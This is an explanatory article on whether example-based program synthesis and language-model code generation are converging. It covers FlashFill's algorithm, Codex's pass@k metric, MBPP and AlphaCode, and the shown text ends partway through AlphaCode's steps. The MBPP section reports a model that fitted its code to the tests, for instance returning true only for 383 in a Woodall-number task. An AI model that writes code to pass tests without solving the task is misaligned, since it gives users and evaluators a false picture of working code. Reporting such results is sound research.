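# Program synthesis from examples and learned code generation: are the two research traditions converging?

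## The two traditions and four meanings of convergence

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a statement of what the program should do. In their survey *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) trace the idea to constructive mathematics in the 1930s and note that computer scientists have long regarded it as the holy grail of their subject. Two research traditions have pursued it, mostly separately. In one, a computer searches for code that reproduces a few examples of the intended program's behaviour. In the other, a neural network trained on large quantities of existing code writes new code, usually from a description in words. Researchers have recently run both kinds of system on the same problems, which raises the question of whether the traditions are converging or trained networks are simply replacing search.

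### Two problems

Someone who wants to reformat a column of names in a spreadsheet can type one finished row, turning "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", and let the computer work out the rule. This is programming by example, which means finding a program from a few input-output examples and no description. Each example pairs an input with the output the program must give for it. The same person could instead write "surname first, then a comma, then the initial". Both the example and the description are specifications, a term for whatever a system is told about the program wanted. A specification can also be a logical formula. For sorting, *Programming by Examples* (Gulwani and Jain, 2019) gives a formula requiring that the output contain exactly the elements of the input and that no element be larger than the one after it. Few computer users could write such a formula, which is one reason for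 preferring examples.

Li and Ellis (2024) formally define the two problems in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, and their definitions, slightly simplified, compare as follows.

| | Programming by example | Writing code from a description |
|---|---|---|
| The system receives | Inputs X₁, X₂, … with their outputs Y₁, Y₂, … | A text, sometimes with a few examples |
| The system returns | A program p from a language L such that p(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ for every i | A program sampled from a language model with the text as its prompt; where examples exist, one that reproduces them |
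| Success | Correct outputs on held-out inputs | Correct outputs on held-out inputs |

The bottom row is the same on both sides, so the same measure can be used for both kinds of system. They differ in the information supplied, and Li and Ellis think this difference is large enough to make programming by example "a qualitatively different problem". A description can nearly specify the program, while a system given only a few examples has to infer an unstated rule.

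In practice the line is blurred. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 974 short Python tasks, each with a description, usually one sentence, and three test cases. The prompts contained both the description and the test cases.

Given a specification, a system searches its program space, the set of all programs it could return, for a suitable one. The simplest search procedure is enumeration, which lists candidate programs in a fixed order, often shortest first, and tests each. But the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh report that one of the best techniques of their day could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, whereas finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints of files, would mean exploring 10⁵⁹⁴³. Researchers in the search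 tradition have therefore usually worked in a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for one kind of task, which limits the programs that can be found.

A language model, by contrast, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and it can write programs because code is text. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every possible next piece. The computer draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn pieces gives the probability of the whole program under the model. Nobody has to supply a grammar, the rules that state which programs a system may write, because the model learns the regularities of Python from its training data. This procedure doesn't run the code, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had their model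 produce up to a hundred programs for each problem and ran them against unit tests, small automatic checks that compare a program's output with the correct one.

### Why examples do not settle the answer

Suppose the only example is 2 → 4. The programs x + 2, 2x and x² all reproduce it, so all three are consistent. Adding 3 → 9 rules out x + 2, which gives 5, and 2x, which gives 6, leaving only x². The choice of second example matters, because 0 → 0 would have ruled out only x + 2.

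A system that has seen only 2 → 4 must still return something, and for that it needs a prior, a preference among programs held before any example is seen. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, combine prior and examples by Bayes' rule, which takes a simple form in this setting. A program without randomness either reproduces an example or fails to, so inconsistent programs drop to probability zero and the consistent ones share out the whole:

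probability of a consistent program = its prior ÷ the total prior of all consistent programs

With made-up priors, and with x + 1 thrown in as a program that fails on the very first example, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Program | Prior | After 2 → 4 | After 3 → 9 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50 | 0 |
| 2x | 0.30 | 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 | 0 |
| x² | 0.10 | 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125 | 0.10 ÷ 0.10 = 1 |
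| x + 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

After one example, x + 2 is still ahead of 2x by four to three. Examples eliminate programs but never change the ratio between any two that remain, so that ratio comes from the prior alone.

The last column reaches certainty only because the space contains just four programs. Suppose we add 5x − 6, which also sends 2 to 4 and 3 to 9, and give it a prior of 0.02 taken from x + 1. After both examples, x² has probability 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.83, and 5x − 6 has about 0.17. If the two priors were swapped, 5x − 6 would be the more probable program after the same examples. The choice matters for new inputs, since x² sends 4 to 16 and 5x − 6 sends it to 14. A third example would not single out one program either. For any number c, the program x² + c(x − 2)(x − 3) agrees with x² on 2 and 3 and, unless c is zero, differs from it at every other input. Each further example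 adds one more factor of this kind, so however many examples the user supplies, infinitely many programs fit them all.

Treating every function as equally likely is also a prior, and a useless one for predicting unseen outputs. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* (artint.info) shows this by counting bits. A yes-or-no function of three yes-or-no inputs is a table with eight rows. Five examples fill five rows and leave three, which can be completed in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, each unseen row is equally likely to be yes or no. Generalisation, meaning correct outputs on held-out inputs, therefore requires a bias towards certain functions.

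Researchers have found such a bias in several places. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based prior probabilities on the length of the input that makes a universal computer produce the data, so shorter explanations get more weight. What counts as short depends on the language, though. For example, x² is short in a language with a built-in squaring instruction. Choosing a domain-specific language is a cruder prior, since it gives every program outside the language zero probability. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) observe in *DeepCoder* that fewer programs fit any set of examples if the language has no "if" statements. This excludes, for instance, the program that returns 4 when x is 2 and 9 otherwise. Much ambiguity can still remain. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh estimate that millions of programs in the language of FlashFill, the example-based feature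 in Microsoft Excel, may fit the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J."

A language model offers a prior learned from data. People write x² far more often than 5x − 6, so a network trained on their code will tend to rank x² higher. Chan and Cotterell used a language model as the prior in this rule, and their algorithm then requested the output for whichever input would best separate the remaining programs. They tested it on CodeARC, a set of 1,114 Python functions that a system must recover from their behaviour. Accuracy was up to 22 percentage points higher than with an agent that let the language model choose the inputs, although it was lower for one of the six models. The prior was overconfident in every model. The group of programs with the most prior weight contained the right one much less often than that weight implied, and this can end the search too early.

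### Two lineages

The search tradition is the older one. Phillip Summers's 1977 paper *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* described a system at IBM that derived recursive LISP programs from examples of what they do. Genetic programming emerged around 1990. It keeps a population of programs, randomly changes them and exchanges parts between them, and breeds from those that score best. In 2011, FlashFill brought program synthesis from examples to ordinary spreadsheet users.

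Learned code generation comes partly from statistical models of source code, which software engineering researchers built to help programmers with existing code. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes learning to program from examples, in its subsection on program synthesis, as an emerging area that did not yet scale to the problems of programming-language and software engineering research. DeepCoder (2016) had already used a neural network to guide a search for programs. The network predicted from the examples which functions the program would need, and the search tried those earlier.

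Learned code generation descends mostly from models of ordinary language. Codex, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, was a GPT language model that Chen and colleagues trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. They presented it as progress on the old problem of program synthesis, citing work from 1963 and 1971, but its methods came from text prediction and its specifications were descriptions in words.

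### Four kinds of convergence

Two traditions converge when they become more alike and each contributes something. In absorption, one tradition takes over the other's tasks without taking its methods. The two outcomes look similar at first, because in both cases language models end up solving problems once solved by search. Telling them apart requires looking separately at tasks, methods, results and communities, because one can converge without the others.

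**Task.** The traditions converge in task when their systems attempt the same problems from the same specification. Sharing a list of problems is not enough. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies compared genetic programming with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a descendant of Codex, on identical tasks but gave Copilot descriptions and genetic programming only examples. One task is to return the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even, and that description already contains most of the program. Hernandez and colleagues ask that both systems receive the same information, have the same number of attempts and use comparable computing power, including the computation used to train the language model. Their own experiment met the first two conditions and left the third for later. Convergence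 also depends on which side moves. If language models take on problems stated by examples while synthesizers learn to accept text, both sides have moved, but if only the language models move, absorption is a better description. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh had already listed specifications mixing examples with natural language among the goals of program synthesis in 2017.

**Method.** Convergence in method would mean hybrid systems that combine a learned model with explicit search over programs, with both parts contributing to the results. The test is to remove each part in turn and see whether the results get worse. Many researchers have wanted such systems. Balog and colleagues set out to integrate neural networks with search techniques "rather than replace them", and Gulwani and Jain argued in 2019 for using machine learning to improve the search, ranking and user interaction of existing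 synthesizers. These are statements of intent, and only measurements can show whether the combination still helped once stronger language models arrived.

A harder case is generate and test, which means producing many candidate programs, running them, and keeping those that pass. Enumerative synthesizers have always done this, but so have programmers, and Chen and colleagues justified their unit tests by pointing to software practice. A language model with a filter at the end is therefore weak evidence of borrowing from the search tradition. The evidence is stronger when the test results determine which programs the system tries next. A language model that reads the examples and writes the right program at the first attempt, without search, would be the purest form of absorption.

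**Results.** Systems can reach the same score on a benchmark and still be quite different, so they have to be compared problem by problem. Hernandez and colleagues found some tasks that only genetic programming solved and others that only OpenAI's GPT-4o solved, which suggests that the two complement each other. If language models had absorbed program synthesis, they would solve nearly everything the synthesizers solve and much more.

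Recent findings point in different directions. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared specialised symbolic tools with GPT-5 on four families of synthesis problems. The tools did about as well as GPT-5 or better in every family, and they were faster. However, GPT-5 had only one attempt per problem, and newer models have since surpassed it. Language models did better in *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of writing queries in the logic-based language Datalog. Six models, given a written request and no example, averaged 52.9% to 54.9% correct, depending on how much they were told about the data. The best result was 75.7%, from Claude Opus 5 with one example added. Symbolic synthesizers learning from examples reached at most 36.0%, even under a protocol that favoured them. Part of this gap must be due to the written requests, which the synthesizers never received.

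**Community.** The two traditions' people, venues and citations can merge or stay apart whatever the systems do. Evidence of a merger would be authors who publish in both programming-language and machine-learning venues, citations in both directions, and benchmarks that both groups treat as their own. Under absorption, the influence would run one way, with machine-learning researchers working on synthesis problems with little reference to the older literature, or synthesis researchers giving up their own techniques for language models. Shared authors are compatible with either account. Kevin Ellis, for example, led the work on DreamCoder, a 2021 synthesis system that learns as it searches, and three years later he and Wen-Ding Li tested language models on programming by example. Deciding which account applies requires looking at what the later papers contain and which works they cite.

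## FlashFill: spreadsheet programs from a few examples

FlashFill completes a spreadsheet column from one or two cells that the user has filled in. Microsoft added it to Excel 2013 as Flash Fill. A 2015 review by Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described it as a first mass-market product of this kind of research. The original algorithm contains no learned model. People designed its programming language and its rules for choosing among programs by hand, drawing on more than thirty years of earlier attempts.

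### Before the spreadsheet

Summers's system, THESYS, built recursive programs with little guessing. It first worked out the specific computation behind each example, then found conditions that tell the inputs apart, and finally rewrote the computations as recurrence relations, which define each case in terms of a smaller one. For example, a program might put brackets round every item of a list, so that (A) becomes ((A)) and (A B) becomes ((A) (B)). The computation for two items brackets the first, then treats the rest as the computation for one item would. The recursive program follows almost mechanically from that relation. The weakness is that the relation appears only if the examples grow in regular steps.

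Ehud Shapiro's *Algorithmic Program Debugging* (1983) treated synthesis as repairing a wrong program. His system worked on a program in Prolog, a language whose programs are logical rules. When the program gave a wrong answer, the system went back through the computation, asking the user whether each intermediate result was right, until it found the faulty rule. It then discarded that rule and tried more specific ones.

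Researchers designing for office workers mostly had users demonstrate tasks. *Your Wish Is My Command* (2001), edited by Henry Lieberman of MIT, describes many systems in which a person performs a task on the screen and the computer generalises the recorded steps. SMARTedit, a text editor by Tessa Lau and colleagues, kept the set of all editing programs that fitted a demonstration. This set is called a version space, an idea from Tom Mitchell's work on machine learning that FlashFill later used. But SMARTedit's users had to show every intermediate step, and its programs could not contain conditions.

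### A small language for text

Gantenbein's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* traces the project to a flight in December 2009, when the passenger next to Microsoft researcher Sumit Gulwani asked him how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names. Gulwani then studied Excel help forums, where people mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. An expert would reply with a program that worked on those examples but often failed on the next row. These exchanges could take days, and in one thread about extracting a code from a product list, the expert needed three attempts.

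In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) set out to replace the expert. A program in his domain-specific language joins pieces of text end to end. Each piece is either fixed text or a copy of the part of an input cell between two positions. The program can specify a position by counting characters from the left or right, or by the surrounding text, such as the first place where a space ends and a capital letter begins. A loop can repeat a piece, which is how a program turns "International Business Machines" into "IBM". At the outermost level, a conditional can choose between sequences of pieces by testing whether the cell contains a certain pattern.

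To turn "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace, A.", one program in this language copies the text from the start of the last word to the end of the cell, adds a comma and a space, copies the first capital letter, and adds a full stop.

### One graph for all the programs

Gulwani's algorithm finds all the programs consistent with an example at once and stores them as a graph. The graph has 13 nodes, one for each position in the output, from 0 before the "L" to 12 after the full stop. An edge runs from every node to every later node, which gives 13 × 12 ÷ 2 = 78 edges. Each edge represents the text between its two positions, so the edge from 0 to 8 represents "Lovelace". Each route from node 0 to node 12 is one way to cut the output into pieces. Since a route can pass through or skip each of the 11 inner nodes, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 routes.

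The algorithm records on each edge all the expressions that produce that edge's text. These always include a constant string, and they also include a copy from the input if the text occurs there.

| Edge | Text | How a program can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 8 | Lovelace | Constant, or copy |
| 8 → 10 | comma and space | Constant only |
| 9 → 10 | space | Constant, or copy of the space in the input |
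| 10 → 11 | A | Constant, or copy |
| 11 → 12 | full stop | Constant only |
| 0 → 12 | Lovelace, A. | Constant only |

Of the 78 stretches, 38 occur in "Ada Lovelace", and three of those occur in two places, so there are 41 possible copies. With the 78 constants, the graph holds 119 entries. Any route, with one entry chosen on each of its edges, is a consistent program. Multiplying the number of entries on each edge of a route, then adding up over all routes, gives 155,727 programs. This count leaves out loops and includes only one way of describing each place in the input.

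The same position can be described in many ways. "Lovelace" begins after four characters, after the first space, at the last capital letter and at the start of the last word. Because the start and end of a copy are independent choices, the algorithm stores a list for each. Five descriptions of the start and four of the end therefore need only nine entries to represent twenty possible copies. The number of edges grows only with the square of the output's length, while the number of routes doubles with each added character.

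### What a second example removes

Suppose the user adds a second example, "Grace Hopper" → "Hopper, G.", whose ten-character output gives a graph of 11 nodes and 55 edges. The algorithm intersects the two graphs by pairing every node of one with every node of the other, and likewise for the edges, which gives 143 node pairs and 4,290 edge pairs. For each edge pair, it keeps only the expressions that both edges contain. Most edge pairs have no expressions in common, and the paths that still lead from start to finish represent the programs consistent with both examples.

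| Piece | Removed by the second example | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | The constant "Lovelace"; starting after four characters | Starting at the last word, the second word or the last capital; stopping at the end of the cell or after twelve characters |
| Comma and space | Copying the fourth character as the space | A constant; or a constant comma and a copy of the first space |
| Initial | The constant "A" | Copying the first character, or the first capital |
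| Full stop | Nothing | A constant |

Some of the remaining programs are wrong. One stops after the twelfth character, which fits the examples only because both names are twelve characters long. On "Barbara Liskov" it would print "Lisk, B.". Using "Alan Turing" as the second example would have ruled out this program, but not those that print a constant "A" for the initial.

When no sequence of pieces fits all the examples, the algorithm sorts the examples into groups, merging two groups whenever they still have a program in common, and looks for a test that separates the groups. Gulwani's name example includes "Dr. Eran Yahav", "Prof. Kathleen S. Fisher" and "Bill Gates, Sr.", all to be written like "Yahav, E.". The resulting program takes the last name from the word before the comma, or from the last word if there is no comma. It takes the initial from the first word not followed by a dot.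 If the algorithm can't find a test, it checks whether dropping one example would solve the problem. One user had typed "Kimberley" for "Kimberly", and the tool flagged the row.

### Choosing among the survivors

FlashFill uses a ranking that Gulwani wrote by hand to choose among the programs that remain after intersection. This ranking serves as the prior. It favours programs with fewer pieces, copies over constants, positions defined by the surrounding text over positions defined by a character count, and broad classes of characters over narrow ones. Gulwani justifies these rules by Occam's razor and admits that some of them are subjective.

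The rules can conflict. After only "Ada Lovelace", the preference for fewer pieces favours a program that prints "Lovelace, A." for everybody, while the preference for copies favours the four-piece program. After "Grace Hopper", every remaining program has at least four pieces, and the preference for surroundings ranks "the end of the cell" above "after twelve characters". However, the published rules do not determine whether to copy from the start of the last word or the start of the second word. For "Mary Ann Evans", the first choice gives "Evans, M." and the second gives "Ann Evans, M.".

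The prototype therefore ran all the remaining programs, including those it had not chosen, on every row and highlighted the cells where their results differed. The user would see "Mary Ann Evans" marked and could correct it, which supplied a third example. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm, fifteen years later, picks its questions on the same principle but uses a language model to weight the programs. It was enough for the remaining programs to agree on the rows in the spreadsheet, so Gulwani's tool did not have to find the one program the user had in mind.

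FlashFill can get the right results by accident. A colleague wanted the page-hit counts of web links in a "pictures" directory, with zero for every other link. FlashFill found a program that checked for six slashes rather than the word "pictures", because all the picture links in his list, and only those, had six. The program was correct for his list, but it would have wrongly given zero for any picture stored directly in the "pictures" directory, whose link has only five.

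On more than 100 problems from forums and the Excel team, the prototype took under 0.1 seconds on average, with up to ten examples per problem. Most problems needed only one round of examples if the user began with one of each format, and none needed more than four rounds. The prototype solved every problem the language could express. Gulwani had designed the language after reading the same kind of forum posts, so these figures do not show how often the method would work on an arbitrary user's column.

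### Working backwards with FlashMeta

Gulwani needed a year to build a robust prototype of FlashFill, and the Excel team took six more months to turn it into a product. Changing the language could mean rewriting the search algorithm. *FlashMeta* (Polozov and Gulwani, 2015) separated the language from the algorithm. Its framework, which Microsoft later named PROSE, supplies the search, while a designer supplies a grammar and a witness function for each operator. A witness function takes the output wanted from an operator and returns the values its arguments must have produced.

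The Lovelace example runs as follows:

1. The output must be "Lovelace, A.". If the program joins a first piece to a remainder, the first piece must have produced one of eleven beginnings, from "L" to "Lovelace, A".
2. For each beginning, the remainder follows. If the first piece gave "Lovelace", the remainder must give ", A.", and the framework treats this as a new, smaller problem of the same kind.
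3. If the first piece is a copy, "Lovelace" must come from the input, where it occupies the stretch from position 4 to position 12. The start must therefore evaluate to 4 and the end to 12.
4. For position 4, the framework lists the patterns that match the text on either side, such as a space on the left and a capital on the right, and counts which match from the left or right this is.

However a program divides "Lovelace", the remainder ", A." is the same, so the same subproblem recurs. The framework solves each subproblem once and stores the answer, which produces FlashFill's graph without anyone programming it. It also picks the best-ranked programs without listing them all. If improving a part always improves the whole program, the framework needs only the best few candidates at each step.

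Polozov and Gulwani found that 12 of 15 earlier synthesis tools fitted this scheme. Microsoft teams rebuilt four of them. FlashFill shrank from 12,000 lines of code to 3,000, and its development time fell from nine months, the figure they use in this comparison, to one. Part of the saving must come from having built the tools before. But a new tool for extracting data from web pages took only six weeks, and its developers had no experience in program synthesis. Rebuilding slowed extraction from text files a little, with the median time on 139 tasks rising from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds.

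The method is fast because its operators are easy to reverse, but this also limits what it can find. "Lovelace" can only have come from a few places in the input. By contrast, an operation that combines two 32-bit numbers by setting each bit that is set in either can produce all ones from 3³² pairs of inputs, almost two quadrillion. Reversing a multiplication means factoring a number, which is infeasible for large ones. In 2011, Gulwani had similarly left alternatives and most forms of repetition out of his patterns so that the algorithm could list all the patterns.

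FlashFill cannot learn a program that its language cannot express, however many examples the user gives. The 2011 language had no operator that changes a letter, so FlashFill could not learn to write surnames in capitals. It also could not turn a date into a day of the week, which takes knowledge that is not in the cell, and it could not add. One user who wanted the sum of the numbers in a string had the tool produce "10+20+30", which Excel could then evaluate as a formula.

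### What Excel offers now

FlashFill produces text that doesn't update when the input changes. In early 2023 Microsoft began to release Formula by Example, which takes the same kind of examples and returns an Excel formula. Solodkin's *More on Formula by Example* (2023) describes it as the next generation of FlashFill's technology. It searches symbolically for formulas that match the examples and ranks them, and it also handles dates and arithmetic. By October 2025, subscribers to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, could use it in Excel for Windows and on the web, and other users could use it on the web for data in tables. According to *Formula by Example like Flash Fill but actually useful*, a comparison by the British accountancy body ICAEW, both features still depend on reasonably consistent data.

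Excel now puts its example-based synthesizer and its language-model features in the same menu. Microsoft's *Turn Copilot formula suggestions on or off in Excel* lists Formula by Example as a Copilot setting and does not name the technique behind it. The next setting controls formula completion, in which Copilot uses headers and nearby cells to propose a formula as soon as the user types an equals sign. Users on the web with a Copilot licence can also describe the formula in words. Microsoft (2025) suggests asking Copilot to extract the state from a customer's address, a task that a FlashFill user would specify with examples.

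In each case the user gets a formula, a program that Excel runs the same way every time. Microsoft also tested a function, =COPILOT, that sent a prompt to a language model from inside a cell and put the answer in the sheet without generating a program. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* reports that Microsoft had warned against using it for numerical calculations. Microsoft retired the function on 14 September 2026, after about a year of testing and before any general release. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* refers users to the Copilot side pane instead. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) says the pane is not a replacement, because a chat answer does not recalculate when its inputs change.

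The side pane has become an agent that can edit the workbook. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) announced step-by-step plans, the use of Python, and a choice of models that includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes*, the October 2026 update added Copilot skills for cleaning data, which was much of FlashFill's purpose.

### Breaking up a failed attempt

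Gulwani's group now also uses language models for programming by example. In *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis*, Khan, Gulwani and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the examples and asked for a Python program or an Excel formula, with no domain-specific language. When the program fails, their system, SymLLM, uses it to construct easier example tasks, instead of the usual approach of showing the model its error and asking again.

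In an illustration of SymLLM, the program must turn "17 Bruce Pl, East Kilbride, Glasgow G75 0PU" into "17 Bruce Pl, G75 0PU", but the model's first program wrongly leaves the city in. SymLLM can keep that program's first operation, which splits the address at the commas, run it on all the inputs, and ask the model for a program that turns the split addresses into the outputs. It can also keep the entire wrong program and ask for a second one that corrects its results. Or it can keep the last operation, which joins two strings with a comma, work out which two strings it should have received, and have the model write one program for the street and one for the postcode.

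The third approach is FlashMeta's backward step without the witness function. Nobody has written an inverse for every Python operation, so the language model predicts the two strings, and the system checks them by running the operation forwards. A fourth approach applies when the first program is right on only some of the examples. The model writes another program for the rest, then a condition that chooses between the two, much as FlashFill does with its groups of examples.

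Khan and colleagues took 327 real text-editing tasks and split each task's examples into given and held-out sets in 18 ways, which made 5,886 problems. They removed every problem that GPT-4o solved on its first attempt or in up to four more attempts after being shown its errors. In Python, 665 problems remained.

| Strategy | Kept from the failed program | Solved, of 665 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the results | Everything | 115 |
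| Continue from the first step | First operation | 86 |
| Work back from the last step | Last operation | 82 |
| Any of these three | | 210 (31.6%) |
| Add a condition | One branch | 25 |

Each of the first three strategies solved some problems that the other two missed. The conditional strategy applied to only 221 of the problems because it needs a program that is right on some examples and wrong on others. With Excel formulas as the target, 1,134 problems remained after filtering, and the first three strategies together solved 223 of them, or 19.7%. An incomplete tool for reading and running Excel formulas lowered this result.

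The gain is smaller when measured against all 5,886 problems. GPT-4o with retries had already solved 88.7% of them in Python, and decomposing the failures raises this to 92.3%. For Excel formulas, the share rises from 80.7% to 84.5%. The experiment had no control in which the model made as many further attempts as SymLLM did without decomposition, so some of the 210 successes may come from the extra attempts. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one would leave fewer failures to decompose.

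SymLLM is still more of a hybrid than a language model with a filter at the end, because the result of running a failed program determines the next task. Its forward and backward decomposition comes from the search tradition. The language model replaces the restricted language, hand-built ranking and witness functions that made up most of FlashFill.

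## Codex: programs from written descriptions

FlashFill infers a rule from a few rows that the user fills in, whereas Codex writes code from a function's name and a sentence describing its purpose. The project began with GPT-3, a general language model that could turn short descriptions into simple Python functions even though OpenAI had not specifically trained it to program. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much better a GPT model would be at this after training on source code.

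### From predicting code to writing it

The Codex researchers collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, dropped those that looked machine-generated, and trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody labels the functions with their purpose, but Python programmers often put a description, called a docstring, just below a function's first line. By learning to predict the code after a docstring, the network learns which code tends to follow which description.

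To get a program out of the model, the researchers gave it a file that stops just after the docstring. A prompt might look like this:

```python
def add_one(numbers: list):
    """Return the list with 1 added to every number.
    >>> add_one([4, 7])
    [5, 8]
    """
```

The first line is the signature, which gives the function's name and inputs. The model continues the file, perhaps with `return [n + 1 for n in numbers]`, and sampling stops when the model begins something else, such as a second function. Like many Python docstrings, this one also contains an input-output example.

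A setting called temperature, T, controls how varied the samples are. The computer raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.2 changes them to 0.88 and 0.12, and a temperature of 0.8 changes them to 0.62 and 0.38. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with a hundred. Variety helps with many attempts because only one attempt has to succeed.

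The Codex researchers expected a model that already handled English well to have an advantage, since the prompts are partly in English. It learned faster but ended up no better than a model trained from scratch.

### HumanEval and pass@k

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems. They wrote the problems by hand to reduce the risk of contamination, which is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems, and more than ten repositories held answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Each HumanEval problem has a function signature, a docstring and an average of 7.7 unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, while GPT-3 solved none.

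These two figures are pass@1 and pass@100. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Drawing exactly k programs per problem would give a noisy figure, so the researchers drew n = 200, counted the c programs that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem before averaging. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs picked at random from the n include no working one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three programs and 56 ways to choose three failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

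A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, uses the observed pass rate c/n directly and gives 0.49 here, but its result is too low on average. Suppose half of a model's programs work, so the true chance of at least one success in two attempts is 0.75, and suppose the researchers draw only two programs. Neither program passes a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The simple formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75.

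Repeated sampling helps most on problems that the model rarely solves. A single Codex program had a 0.9 chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, but only a 0.17 chance of correctly summing the odd numbers in even positions. For a function that had to unscramble text scrambled by a given method, the chance was 0.005. With a hundred attempts, at least one correct program is almost certain for the first two problems, and the chance for the third rises to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.39.

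Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of a hundred sampled programs passes the tests, so a user without the tests would still have to find the working program. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% with a hundred. When the researchers instead picked one of the hundred programs by highest average log-probability per token, without running any code, the model solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from sampling therefore depended on having the tests.

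The tests also accepted some wrong programs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) read one accepted solution from their own model for each of 50 HumanEval problems. They judged 30% of these solutions incorrect.

Pass@k is still in use. Snorkel AI (2026) reports pass@1 and pass@3 for its Senior SWE-Bench, and adds pass^3, the share of tasks that a model solves in all three trials. If a model solves a task half the time, its chance of at least one success in three trials is 0.875, and its chance of three successes is 0.125.

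### Examples in the prompt

A month after Codex, Austin and colleagues at Google published MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a benchmark of 974 tasks. Their models, unlike Codex, had trained on web pages and dialogue rather than collections of source files. The researchers sampled 80 programs for each of 500 test tasks and counted a task as solved if any program passed all three of its tests. Their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved about 60%.

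They also varied the number of tests shown in the prompt beside the description.

| Tests in the prompt | Tasks solved | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the function's name | 43.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 16.8% |

The first test added twelve percentage points, and the next two together added about three. Austin and colleagues concluded that the model mostly did not use the tests to work out what the function should do. Much of the first test's benefit may come from showing how to call the function and what type of result to return. In FlashFill, by contrast, the second example is often more useful than the first.

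Better descriptions made a large difference. Austin and colleagues edited a subset of the tasks by hand, clarifying vague descriptions and correcting faulty tests. On 100 tasks run in both forms, the largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited versions. The outcome differed on 38 tasks, and in 15 of those only the wording had changed, usually to add detail.

Occasionally the model fitted its code to the tests instead of solving the task. One task was to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63. Its three tests used 383, which is a Woodall number, and 254 and 200, which are not. The model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else.

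A less obvious failure came from a task to delete the first and last occurrence of a letter. None of the tests used a word with more than two occurrences, and every program the model wrote deleted every occurrence. To estimate how common such errors were, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. The model had solved 33 of these by the original tests, but only 29 by both sets, so about 12% of the apparent successes were wrong. Like the FlashFill program that counted slashes, these programs were right on every available example but wrong on other inputs.

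### Examples as a filter

AlphaCode, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, used examples to discard programs. It was tested on contest problems from Codeforces, where the description often presents the task as a story and includes one or two worked examples. Contestants submit programs to a server that runs them on hidden tests and penalises wrong submissions. Li and colleagues therefore allowed the system only ten submissions per problem, however many programs it generated.

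For each problem, AlphaCode does the following:

1. It samples up to a million programs or more, half in Python and half in C++. Each prompt carries a randomly chosen topic and difficulty rating, which makes the programs more varied.
2. It runs every program on the examples in the problem statement and discards those that fail. This removes about 99% of them and can still leave tens of thousands.
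3. A second model, trained to write test inputs, invents new ones. AlphaCode runs the remaining programs on these inputs and groups together the programs that give identical outputs.
4. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

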